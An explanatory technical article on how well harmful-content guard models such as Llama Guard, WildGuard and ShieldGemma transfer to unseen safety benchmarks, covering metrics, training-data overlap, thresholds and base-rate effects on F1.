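# How well classifiers of harmful prompts and responses transfer to benchmarks they were not trained on

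## Harmfulness classifiers and what counts as transfer

A harmfulness classifier is a program that reads a prompt to a language model, or the model's reply, and labels the text harmful or harmless. Companies that run chatbots use these classifiers to block requests for help with weapons, fraud or child abuse. Researchers use them to count how often a model complies with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get it to fulfill requests it would otherwise refuse. Many current classifiers are guard models, which are general language models trained further to classify harm. The training examples come from a few datasets that differ in their sources of text and definitions of harm, but a deployed classifier must also label text from other sources. Transfer means a classifier's performance on a dataset that supplied none of its training examples, with its weights (the numbers set during training)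 unchanged.

*Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) gives a common formal definition of moderation, in which a function f_p(x) equals 1 if the content x is harmful under a policy p, and 0 otherwise. Because the label depends on the policy, two datasets with different policies can give the same sentence opposite labels and both be correct. Some apparent transfer failures are due to such policy differences.

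### What a classifier reads and what it answers

A classifier can screen prompts before they reach the chatbot, or replies before they reach the user. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) used their guard model to screen both prompts to an open chatbot and its replies. The share of harmful jailbreak prompts that succeeded fell from 79.8% to 2.4%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.0% to 0.4%.

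A classifier can also take as input a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while producing an output. *PAM* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues, 2025) attaches small scoring heads to a model's internal representation, one for each policy rule, so that a single pass through the model scores every rule. A small classifier like this is called a probe when the underlying model's weights are kept fixed.

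A classifier may judge whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the model refused. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) treats prompt and response classification as separate tasks because users mostly ask for information and models mostly supply it. Refusal also needs its own label. In an example from Rao and colleagues, a user asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program. The correct answer and the reply "I can't provide instructions for acts of violence" are both harmless, but only the second is a refusal.

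In practice, classifying prompts and classifying responses overlap. Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023), in *SimpleSafetyTests*, point out that a filter can judge the prompt alone, the response alone, or the response given the prompt. They prefer the last because harm arises only when a model complies. But a filter that sees the prompt may grade the prompt instead of the response. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, replaced responses with a single blank space, which ought to count as safe. The first Llama Guard gave "safe" an average probability of 62% when the prompt was harmless and 29% when it was harmful. For Llama Guard 3, the figures were 63% and 16%. These models' response scores therefore depend partly on the prompt, which matters on any benchmark that pairs harmful requests with harmless refusals.

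Guard models usually answer in words, and evaluators turn the verdict word into a number. If z(safe) and z(unsafe) are the raw scores the model assigns to the two possible words, then

p(unsafe) = exp(z(unsafe)) / [exp(z(safe)) + exp(z(unsafe))].

The classifier calls an item harmful when this probability exceeds a threshold, often 0.5.

### The metrics

Take harmful as the positive class. At a given threshold, let TP be the number of harmful items flagged, FN the harmful items missed, FP the harmless items flagged, and TN the harmless items passed. Then:

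- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that are harmful;
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful items that the classifier flags;
- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless items that it flags;
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Two other measures, AUC and AUPRC, assess how well the scores rank items without fixing a threshold. AUC is the area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Evaluators compute it by lowering the threshold one item at a time and summing (R_k − R_(k−1)) × P_k, where P_k and R_k are precision and recall at step k. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on any dataset, but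 an AUPRC equal to the dataset's share of harmful items.

A classifier can rank items well and still have a poor F1. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's moderation service had an AUPRC of 0.895 but an F1 of 0.34 on the paper's own test set. The service ranked most harmful items above most harmless ones, but its cut-off was far too high for that dataset's policy.

### The benchmarks

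Ten benchmarks recur in this literature. The sizes below are for the test sets evaluators normally use, as listed by Rao et al. and Liu et al.

| Benchmark | Source of the text | Test items | Harmful | Who set the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Real user queries to the Vicuna chatbot demo | 2,853 prompts | 13% | Four researchers |
| OpenAI Moderation | Web pages and model-generated text | 1,680 prompts | 31% | OpenAI's annotators |
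| Aegis | Anthropic's HH-RLHF prompts | 359 prompts | 65% | 12 annotators, at least three per item |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Hand-written | 100 prompts | 100% | Its authors |
| HarmBench | Prompts meant to elicit harm; replies from many models, mostly under attack | 239 prompts; 602 responses | 100%; 45% | By design; human labellers |
| WildGuardTest | Synthetic direct and jailbreak prompts with model replies | 1,725 pairs | 44% of prompts; 17% of responses | Three annotators per item |
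| WildJailbreak | Synthetic jailbreak-style prompts | 2,250 prompts | 89% | The intent built in at generation |
| XSTest | Hand-written | 450 prompts | 44% | Its authors |
| BeaverTails | Largely HH-RLHF prompts, replies from Alpaca-7B | Samples of 2,000 to 3,021 responses | 55–57% | Human annotators |
| SafeRLHF | BeaverTails prompts, replies from Alpaca models | Sample of 2,000 responses | 50% | Human annotators |

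The full ToxicChat dataset (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has 10,166 queries, of which 7.1% are toxic. Lin, Wang and colleagues treated queries as non-toxic if Google's Perspective API, an older toxicity scorer, rated them clearly harmless, and had people label the rest. The human-labelled test portion therefore has a higher share of toxic queries than real traffic.

The prompts in SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench are all harmful, so precision on them is always 1, F1 reduces to 2 × recall / (1 + recall), and a classifier that flags everything scores 100%. Rao and colleagues report an F1 of 93.0% for the first Llama Guard on SimpleSafetyTests, which implies a recall of about 87%, the same as the accuracy that Ghosh and colleagues report for it.

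*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for the opposite error, blocking safe prompts. It contains 250 safe prompts that use the vocabulary of dangerous ones, such as a question about killing weeds in a garden, and 200 unsafe counterparts that differ by a small edit.

"Aegis" can mean two datasets. The 359 prompts in the table come from the first version, whose annotators labelled whole conversations. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) expanded the collection to 34,248 samples, including 1,984 for testing. In this version, when human annotators had called a conversation unsafe, three language models voted on the response's label.

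### What "without fine-tuning" allows

To count as transfer, a result must at least come from a classifier that was not trained on the target dataset. This excludes one experiment in the Llama Guard paper, which measured how quickly the classifier adapts to new data. Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard further on ToxicChat and found that with 20% of the training data it matched a plain Llama 2 trained on all of it.

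Changing a classifier's prompt can reverse its ranking against another classifier, even when its weights stay fixed. On the OpenAI Moderation set, Inan and colleagues measured an AUPRC of 0.837 for Llama Guard with its own policy text, 0.847 with OpenAI's category names and short descriptions in the instruction, and 0.872 when they also added two to four examples per category. OpenAI's own service scored 0.856, so Llama Guard beats it "without fine-tuning" only if that term allows examples in the prompt. Changing the policy text seems fair, since Llama Guard was built to read a policy, but adding examples is harder to defend because they show the model how the target benchmark is labeled.

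Choosing a threshold also raises the question of what counts as transfer. Vidgen and colleagues fixed a cut-off of 0.5 for the Perspective API in advance. Inan and colleagues tried all six possible cut-offs for Microsoft's Azure service and kept the best one for each dataset, which uses the target's labels even though the model's weights don't change. Fatehkia and colleagues argue that deployers should set the threshold, because tolerance for false alarms varies by application. That is reasonable for a product, but a score at a threshold picked on the test set is an upper bound on what someone without labels for that data would get. Batch calibration, one of the corrections that Liu and colleagues test, is an intermediate case because it adjusts a model's scores using the target's texts without their labels.

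Transfer scores also depend on how researchers map a dataset's labels onto harmful and harmless. The first Aegis dataset has a "Needs Caution" label for ambiguous items, which make up 148 of the 1,199 in its full test set. Ghosh and colleagues trained one version of their model with that label mapped to unsafe and another with it mapped to safe. On OpenAI Moderation, which neither version had trained on, the first had an F1 score of 0.68 and the second 0.77. Evaluators who test on Aegis face a similar choice, and neither option is obviously right.

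The strictest definition of transfer requires the classifier's weights, threshold, policy text and label mapping to be frozen before anyone looks at the target benchmark. Few published comparisons fully meet this definition.

### Three levels of novelty

Evidence of transfer depends as much on how new the test material is as on what stays frozen. The weakest evidence comes from a test split whose source also supplied training data. Llama Guard's in-house test set is a random quarter held out from the same collection as its training data, so a high score on it is little evidence of performance on other text.

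Sometimes the overlap is less visible. Rao and colleagues list Aegis among their public benchmarks, but WildGuard's training data includes 3,099 prompts from the Aegis training set. They relabelled those prompts with GPT-4, so the classifier was trained on Aegis prompts but not on their original labels. Their ablations (retrainings with one part of the data left out) give an idea of how much the overlap helps. When they removed the annotator-written portion, which contains the Aegis prompts along with other Anthropic data, F1 on Aegis fell from 89.4% to 79.4%. F1 on ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation and the HarmBench prompts changed by a point or less.

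Most claims about transfer rest on held-out benchmarks, which are datasets that contributed nothing to training. Benchmarks can be held out to different degrees, because the datasets are related. Anthropic's red-teaming and harmlessness data supplied the prompts for Llama Guard's training set, for Aegis and for much of BeaverTails, and SafeRLHF reuses the BeaverTails prompts. A held-out benchmark can therefore contain questions that also appear in a classifier's training data. WildGuard's results on ToxicChat show how much related training data can help. Its training set has no ToxicChat examples, but it includes 1,888 real user prompts from two other chat logs, one published by LMSYS, the group that hosted the Vicuna demo. These prompts make up about 2% of the training set, and leaving them out lowered F1 on ToxicChat by 10.3 points.

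A benchmark can also influence a classifier's training data without any test items being included. Rao and colleagues generated harmless training prompts to match XSTest's ten categories, so XSTest tests WildGuard on new sentences of types it was trained on. For AEGIS2.0, Ghosh and colleagues chose their panel of labelling models by how well it agreed with WildGuard, then reported results on WildGuardTest.

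The most demanding level is transfer to prompts that nobody has published. A guard model starts from a base model pretrained on web text, which may include a public benchmark even if the guard model's makers never used it. Vidgen and colleagues took none of their 100 prompts from existing datasets or real conversations, so the prompts were new in November 2023. But they released them online under an open licence, and the training data of any base model pretrained since then may include them. Testing on private traffic avoids this problem, but outsiders can't check the result.

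### Early results

Transfer was a concern before guard models existed. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI built its moderation service. On OpenAI's private production traffic, a classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples and 69,000 synthetic ones reached an AUPRC of 0.551 for hateful content and 0.086 for self-harm. Adding 60,000 labelled production samples raised those figures to 0.843 and 0.621. Markov and colleagues attribute the first classifier's weakness to a difference between public datasets, which consist mostly of short items from places like Twitter and Wikipedia, and production prompts, which were much longer and often contained worked examples.

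They also found that the model used a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes text harmful. The model gave high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because many of its hateful training examples were short tweets. Testing on a split from the same source can miss a shortcut like this.

Lin and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison a year later, training the same small language model, RoBERTa-base, separately on six older datasets and testing each version on ToxicChat. F1 ranged from 0% for a movie-review dataset to 51.6% for ConvAbuse, a collection of abuse aimed at conversational AI. Jigsaw's comment data gave 28.4%. Training on all six together gave 42.7%, worse than ConvAbuse alone, so more data did not make up for the mismatch with ToxicChat. Training on ToxicChat itself gave 72.1%. Off-the-shelf services were usually right when they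 flagged something but missed most toxic examples. OpenAI's, for instance, had a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 11.7%.

Llama Guard appeared in December 2023. Inan and colleagues trained Llama 2, in its 7-billion-parameter size, on three quarters of a set of 13,997 prompts and responses that Meta's in-house red team had labelled. They then reported prompt classification on two public datasets that had contributed nothing to training. The scores are AUPRC, with the target's categories in Llama Guard's instruction:

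| Classifier | Llama Guard's own test set | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective API | 0.728 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard and OpenAI's service each come first on their own data. None of the three classifiers was trained on ToxicChat, and all three score lowest there. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because toxic items are rarer in ToxicChat, which by itself lowers AUPRC. It is safer to compare the classifiers within the ToxicChat column, where Llama Guard has a small lead of 0.038 over OpenAI's service. But when Ghosh and colleagues re-ran the released Llama Guard on ToxicChat for the first *AEGIS* paper, they got 0.664 instead of 0.626, so two runs of the same weights differed by as much as the two classifiers did.

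## Released classifiers scored side by side on public benchmarks

Most evidence on transfer comes from running guard models, unchanged, on a set of public benchmarks and comparing their scores. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compares thirteen models this way. One is the paper's own LLaDA-Guard, which classifies text by whether a "safe" or an "unsafe" label better explains it, instead of predicting a verdict word. The others come from Google (ShieldGemma), IBM (Granite Guardian), Meta (Llama Guard 3 and 4), NVIDIA (NemoGuard), Alibaba (Qwen3Guard) and the Allen Institute for AI (WildGuard).

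Lek and colleagues ran each model with its developer's own input template and recommended settings, and used a threshold of 0.5 throughout. They used three benchmarks of prompts and three of responses. One of the response sets, XSTest-Resp, contains 446 replies from several language models to XSTest prompts, 78 of them harmful. Rao and colleagues made it for the WildGuard paper. A seventh dataset, PHTest, contains only harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito", so they measured the share of prompts that each classifier lets through.

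| Classifier | ToxicChat | OpenAI Mod. | XSTest | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest-Resp | Average F1 | PHTest correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 77.6 | 75.1 | 88.8 | 93.0 | 82.2 | 92.8 | 84.9 | 87.9 |
| WildGuard 7B | 70.6 | 72.6 | 94.6 | 92.4 | 84.1 | 94.7 | 84.8 | 77.0 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 76.8 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 92.4 | 77.1 | 88.9 | 83.2 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68.9 | 68.5 | 90.8 | 89.7 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 82.8 | 80.2 |
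| Qwen3Guard 4B | 69.0 | 68.3 | 89.7 | 89.6 | 86.7 | 91.6 | 82.5 | 76.2 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 72.8 | 73.0 | 85.5 | 91.6 | 81.1 | 90.1 | 82.3 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 64.4 | 66.1 | 85.7 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 88.6 | 80.0 | 68.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 54.0 | 79.1 | 88.4 | 88.6 | 67.8 | 90.4 | 78.1 | 94.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 51.2 | 73.7 | 83.4 | 87.6 | 69.8 | 89.0 | 75.8 | 93.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 68.3 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 62.7 | 68.8 | 86.7 | 74.6 | 89.8 |
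| Granite Guardian 2B | 37.9 | 60.2 | 79.9 | 89.1 | 74.6 | 79.1 | 70.1 | 27.9 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 30.2 | 50.9 | 41.2 | 28.2 | 28.5 | 34.9 | 35.7 | 98.0 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 17.0 | 16.2 | 70.8 | 26.2 | 25.2 | 56.4 | 35.3 | 97.5 |
| *Flagging everything* | *13–23* | *47* | *62* | *67* | *71–73* | *30* | *48–50* | *0* |

The last row shows the F1 of a baseline filter that flags every item, which is 2p/(1 + p) if a share p of the items is harmful. The ranges reflect different versions of ToxicChat and BeaverTails.

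### How much the averages mean

The order of the top few models is close to arbitrary. LLaDA-Guard leads WildGuard by 0.08 points, equivalent to half a point on one benchmark, and a single reply in XSTest-Resp can change WildGuard's score on that benchmark by about 0.6 points. Without SafeRLHF, WildGuard would be ahead by 0.02 points. If the two XSTest columns were left out instead, LLaDA-Guard would lead WildGuard by two points and NemoGuard would be second. Qwen3Guard 8B comes first when the models are ranked by AUPRC.

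Each classifier's scores differ much more from one benchmark to another, so a good score on one held-out benchmark is a poor guide to the score on the next. WildGuard scores 94.6 on XSTest and 70.6 on ToxicChat, and Llama Guard 3 scores 88.4 and 54.0 on the same two benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 ranks first of the thirteen classifiers on OpenAI Moderation but ninth on ToxicChat, though both are prompt benchmarks. Qwen3Guard 4B ranks first on BeaverTails but ninth on OpenAI Moderation.

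Raw F1 scores can also mislead when the share of harmful items differs between benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 scores 67.8 on BeaverTails and 54.0 on ToxicChat, but a filter that flagged everything would outscore it on BeaverTails and get less than half its score on ToxicChat. Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 9B also fall below that baseline on BeaverTails. This doesn't make the three models useless there, because F1 penalizes misses heavily when more than half the items are harmful. They rarely flag harmless text in other tests, so their errors on BeaverTails are probably mostly misses. The other two ShieldGemma models score very low partly because they flag little at the 0.5 threshold.

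### Prompts and responses

Eleven of the thirteen models have a higher average F1 on the three response benchmarks than on the three prompt benchmarks. LLaDA-Guard averages 89.3 on responses and 80.5 on prompts, WildGuard averages 90.4 and 79.2, and Llama Guard 3 averages 82.2 and 73.9.

The gap between prompt and response scores mostly shrinks on XSTest and XSTest-Resp, whose prompts and replies share a source. WildGuard scores 0.2 points higher on the replies than on the prompts, Llama Guard 3 scores 2.0 higher and LLaDA-Guard 4.0. The higher overall scores on responses may therefore not mean that responses are easier to judge. Most of the overall difference comes from ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, on which no model reaches 80. Both contain text that people wrote for purposes other than testing safety, whereas researchers or red-teamers wrote most of the prompts behind the other four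 benchmarks. This suggests that the classifiers may transfer less well to ordinary text, although ToxicChat's low share of toxic prompts also reduces F1, and OpenAI labelled its set under its own policy.

A classifier might get a high response score by judging only the prompt. The SafeRLHF results are some evidence that most of the classifiers judge the response too. Lek and colleagues kept only prompts that had both a safe and an unsafe response, so a classifier that ignored the responses could score at most 67. Ten of the thirteen models score 87 or more.

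The prompt still affects how some classifiers judge a response. In a separate test, Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and asked the classifiers to judge the response. With the unsafe prompt, the share of responses flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard, 21 for Llama Guard 3 and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It barely changed for NemoGuard and ShieldGemma, which use separate templates for prompts and responses. A benchmark with many harmless refusals of harmful requests would lower the scores of Qwen3Guard and WildGuard more than these response benchmarks do.

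### False alarms on harmless prompts

On PHTest, Llama Guard 3 correctly passes 94.8% of the harmless prompts, WildGuard 77.0%, and Granite Guardian 2B 28%. ShieldGemma 27B and 2B score highest, but a classifier that flags nothing would score 100%, so their scores are little evidence that they can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Among the other models, those with high average F1 tend to do worse on PHTest. Of the seven with an average of 80 or more, only LLaDA-Guard passes more than 81% of the prompts. The next three, Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma 9B, all pass about 90% or more. The models' scores therefore differ partly because some models are stricter than others, and average F1 over these six benchmarks favours the stricter ones.

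WildGuard's results suggest that its ability to avoid false alarms transfers only partly to new benchmarks. Its F1 of 94.6 on XSTest means it wrongly flagged at most 23 of the 250 harmless prompts, or 9%. On PHTest, its false alarm rate is 23%. Both benchmarks test for the same error, but WildGuard was trained on prompts modeled on XSTest's categories. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because PHTest's prompts were generated specifically to provoke false refusals and may be harder.

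Whether a classifier wrongly flags a harmless prompt also depends on the kind of alarming word in it. Lek and colleagues also tested classifiers on NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read. WildGuard flagged only 5 of the prompts, LLaDA-Guard flagged none, and a Granite Guardian model flagged 20.

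### WildGuard's data and its 2024 evaluation

Two years earlier, Rao and colleagues had run the comparison that many later papers copied. They trained their classifier on 86,759 items, about 87% of them synthetic. GPT-4 wrote harmful requests on specific topics within 13 categories of harm, along with harmless requests that looked alarming or touched on sensitive subjects. They rewrote many requests of both kinds as jailbreaks, each combining two to seven tactics taken from real chat logs. A group of language models then wrote both a refusal and a compliant reply to some of the prompts, and GPT-4 checked the labels. In a sample of 500 items, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 92% of prompt labels but only 82% of response-harm labels.

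WildGuardTest comes from the same process as WildGuard's training data, with human labels, so WildGuard's F1 of 88.9 on its prompts is not evidence of transfer. The test is a better measure of transfer for other teams' classifiers. Llama Guard 2 scored 85.6 on direct prompts and 46.1 on jailbreaks, and the first Llama Guard fell from 70.5 to 32.6. WildGuard fell only from 91.7 to 85.5, but its training data contain jailbreaks from the same generator as the test's.

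On five public prompt benchmarks, WildGuard averaged 86.1, ahead of GPT-4 at 84.6 and both versions of NVIDIA's Aegis-Guard at 80.0 each. WildGuard's training data included prompts from the training set of one of these benchmarks, Aegis. Without that benchmark, its lead over GPT-4 shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.6. Two of the other four benchmarks contain only harmful prompts. WildGuard did not lead on either of the two that also include harmless prompts, ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation. The permissive version of Aegis-Guard beat it on ToxicChat by 73.0 to 70.8, and four classifiers beat it on OpenAI Moderation.

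In the same evaluation, classifiers usually led on their own project's benchmark and scored much lower on others. OpenAI's moderation service had the best score on OpenAI's own data, 79.0, but got 25.4 on ToxicChat. BeaverDam, a classifier built from BeaverTails training data, led on BeaverTails with 89.9 but got 58.4 on HarmBench responses. A classifier made for HarmBench led there with 87.0 but got 52.4 on SafeRLHF. WildGuard was an exception on one task, scoring slightly below GPT-4 and a classifier called MD-Judge on WildGuardTest responses.

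Rao and colleagues' ablations suggest why a classifier's score on its developers' own benchmark predicts little about its scores on others. Removing the synthetic jailbreaks from the training data lowered the score on WildGuardTest's jailbreak prompts by 8.4 points, but the public prompt average by only 1.5. Removing the synthetic direct requests slightly raised the total prompt score on WildGuardTest, from 88.9 to 89.8, but lowered the public average by 2.5. A developer who tuned the training mix on WildGuardTest alone would have dropped the direct requests, even though they help on other benchmarks.

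Newer models haven't always transferred better. On ToxicChat, Rao and colleagues measured scores of 61.6 for the first Llama Guard and 47.1 for Llama Guard 2. Lek and colleagues later measured 54.0 for Llama Guard 3 and 51.2 for Llama Guard 4. The two teams' figures should be roughly comparable, since their scores for WildGuard were nearly the same (70.8 and 70.6).

Rao and colleagues and Lek and colleagues also report WildGuard scores within half a point of each other on OpenAI Moderation, BeaverTails and XSTest-Resp. But on SafeRLHF, the first team reports 64.2 and the second 92.4, even though the second says it followed the first's method for selecting items. In Rao and colleagues' 2024 results, only GPT-4 and BeaverDam beat the 67 that a classifier would score by flagging every item, which suggests a problem with the labels or a different release of the dataset. Until someone explains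 the discrepancy, SafeRLHF scores from different papers shouldn't be compared.

### Which scores count as transfer

The table below lists what is known about each classifier's training data, to show which scores measure transfer. "Related" means that a benchmark shares a source of prompts with the training data, or that developers imitated the benchmark when writing that data.

| Classifier | Known training data | Not transfer | Related benchmarks |
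|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Its own training set, with Aegis prompts | WildGuardTest, Aegis | XSTest, XSTest-Resp, BeaverTails, SafeRLHF |
| LLaDA-Guard | 40,000 examples from the WildGuard and Aegis 2.0 training sets | WildGuardTest, Aegis, Aegis 2.0 | XSTest, XSTest-Resp, BeaverTails, SafeRLHF |
| NemoGuard | Aegis 2.0 | Aegis, Aegis 2.0 | BeaverTails, SafeRLHF |
| Aegis-Guard | Llama Guard's data, then Aegis | Aegis | BeaverTails, SafeRLHF |
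| BeaverDam | BeaverTails | BeaverTails | SafeRLHF |
| Llama Guard 1 and 2 | Anthropic red-team prompts and in-house data | Meta's in-house test set | Aegis, BeaverTails, SafeRLHF |
| Llama Guard 3 and 4, Qwen3Guard, ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian | Not published in full | Unknown | Unknown |

Lek and colleagues compare models on six benchmarks. LLaDA-Guard, WildGuard and NemoGuard were not trained on any of these benchmarks' training splits, so their eighteen scores measure transfer. The other ten models account for most of the scores, and nobody outside the companies that built them can check what they were trained on. Qwen3Guard's lead on BeaverTails, for example, could come from better generalization or from BeaverTails examples in its training data.

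Scores on benchmarks related to a classifier's training data call for caution, even where the data are public. WildGuard has an advantage on XSTest-Resp because its harmless training prompts imitate XSTest and because Rao and colleagues generated the benchmark's replies with the same group of language models that wrote WildGuard's training responses. LLaDA-Guard shares some of this advantage, since 29% of its training examples come from WildGuard's data. The six benchmarks are also less varied than they seem, because SafeRLHF reuses the prompts of BeaverTails and XSTest-Resp reuses those of XSTest.

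### Comparisons by outsiders

Rao et al. and Lek et al. each ranked their own model first. A developer who chooses the benchmarks and settings can get this result without being dishonest, so comparisons by people with no model of their own are stronger evidence.

GuardBench, released in November 2024, combines 40 safety datasets and includes prompts in German, French, Italian and Spanish. According to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, the four best Granite Guardian models scored 85% or 86%, while the NVIDIA and Meta models in the top ten scored between 76% and 82%. IBM trained Granite Guardian only on English data, so its results in the other languages depend on transfer from English, which IBM Research credits to the multilingual base model. IBM did not build the benchmark, but it is reporting on its own models.

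Combining more datasets doesn't by itself make a benchmark a better test of transfer. *Poly-Guard* (2025) objects that GuardBench inherits the limitations of the datasets it combines. A combined benchmark also inherits any overlap with training data, as GuardZoo does. Introduced in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), GuardZoo gathers 32,460 items from nine datasets and relabels them under one set of 15 categories, which removes some of the conflicts between policies. But half of the items come from two datasets, with 9,219 from Aegis 2.0 and 6,939 from WildGuard's data. Many of these must come from the training splits, because the Aegis 2.0 test split has only about 2,000 samples and WildGuard's test set has 1,725 prompt-response pairs. Much of GuardZoo's text would therefore already be in the training data of WildGuard, NemoGuard or LLaDA-Guard, under different labels.

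*Safety-Flag* (Hu, July 2026) is a smaller comparison that addresses the overlap more directly. Hu ran four guard models and six general-purpose language models on the same items, about 200 from each of seven benchmarks, half harmful and half harmless. Hu left out one benchmark, about everyday moral judgments, when scoring the guard models because it was outside their purpose. The other six were BeaverTails, XSTest, WildGuard's data, Aegis, ToxiGen (statements about social groups) and ToxiChat (dialogues, unrelated to the similarly named ToxicChat).

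| Classifier | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, a general model | 20.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of six general models | 32.9% | 18.2% |

The guard models rank in the same order as in Lek and colleagues' table, with WildGuard ahead of Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma 9B last. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma rarely flag harmless text, but they rank lower because they miss a third and a half of the harmful items, respectively. Hu attributes ShieldGemma's misses on BeaverTails to its policy, which covers only four types of harm.

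WildGuard's low error rates were measured partly on items from its own dataset, an overlap that Hu notes, and from Aegis, which supplied some of its training prompts. Even with that advantage, its average across the two kinds of error is 12.0%, not far below the 14.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, a general model more than four times as large that wasn't trained as a guard model. Safety training may improve accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks less than the guard models' own papers suggest, and may do more to make a small model competitive with a large one.

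A third comparison, *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, tested each model on 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest, and weighted the three datasets equally in the average. It found no single best model, because some caught more harmful prompts but also blocked more harmless ones. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, produced the comparison with NVIDIA, which sells guard models and made four of those tested. Artificial Analysis states that it did the analysis independently.

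Artificial Analysis published every instruction it used, which is unusual. Models that need a policy at runtime received a broad one that stayed the same across all three datasets. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, that policy included six labelled examples, among them a harmless question about historical terrorist attacks. None of the examples came from a benchmark, but XSTest has a category of harmless questions about historical events. Models running on their own templates got no such help.

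The choice of benchmarks also biases the comparison. WildGuardTest is WildGuard's own test set, and XSTest influenced WildGuard's training data, so only ToxicChat gives WildGuard a reasonably clean test of transfer. NVIDIA's 4-billion-parameter reasoning model uses an instruction that repeats WildGuard's almost word for word, which suggests that NVIDIA drew on WildGuard's work and perhaps its training data. If NVIDIA did use the training data, WildGuardTest would not be fully held out for that model either.

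### Why rankings don't explain themselves

Even a clean ranking would not explain why one classifier transfers better than another. LLaDA-Guard and WildGuard differ in their base model, their training objective, the size and content of their training sets, and the definition of harm behind the labels. NemoGuard is a closer match for LLaDA-Guard because both were trained on Aegis 2.0, but LLaDA-Guard was also trained on WildGuard's data and has a different base model and objective. Any of these differences could account for the 1.7 points between their averages.

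Side-by-side scores are weak evidence of whether classifiers have learned a harmfulness signal common to all datasets. The better models score far above the flag-everything baseline on most benchmarks, including sets that supplied none of their training examples, so something they learned carries over. That could be a general ability to recognize harmful intent, or a list of topics and phrases that recur because so many safety datasets descend from the same Anthropic prompts. WildGuard's false alarms on PHTest suggest that wording accounts for at least some of the transfer.

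## How thresholds, calibration and conflicting labels change the scores

A guard model with an F1 of 90 on one benchmark and 65 on another may be worse at telling harmful text from harmless text on the second. But F1 can also fall because harmful items are rarer in the second benchmark, the threshold doesn't suit its text, or its labels follow a different policy. In several published cases, these last three causes account for much of the drop.

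### The share of harmful items

A classifier's F1 score can change with the share of harmful prompts in a benchmark, even if its recall and false-positive rate stay the same. For example, suppose a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. On 2,000 prompts, half of them harmful, it catches 900 harmful prompts, misses 100 and wrongly flags 50 harmless ones, so its F1 is 1,800/1,950, or 0.92. If only 7% of the prompts are harmful, about the share in the full ToxicChat dataset, it catches 126 harmful prompts, misses 14 and wrongly flags 93 of the 1,860 harmless ones. Its F1 falls to 252/359, or 0.70.

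In general, if a share p of the items is harmful, and the classifier has recall r and false-positive rate f, then

F1 = 2pr / [p(1 + r) + (1 − p)f].

The table applies this to the same classifier. The last column shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes.

| Share of harmful items | Precision | F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 13% | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
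| 7% | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.62 |

A 20-point drop from a balanced benchmark to one like ToxicChat is not by itself evidence of poor transfer, because the score falls as harmful items get rarer. AUPRC falls for the same reason. AUC does not, but few papers on guard models report it.

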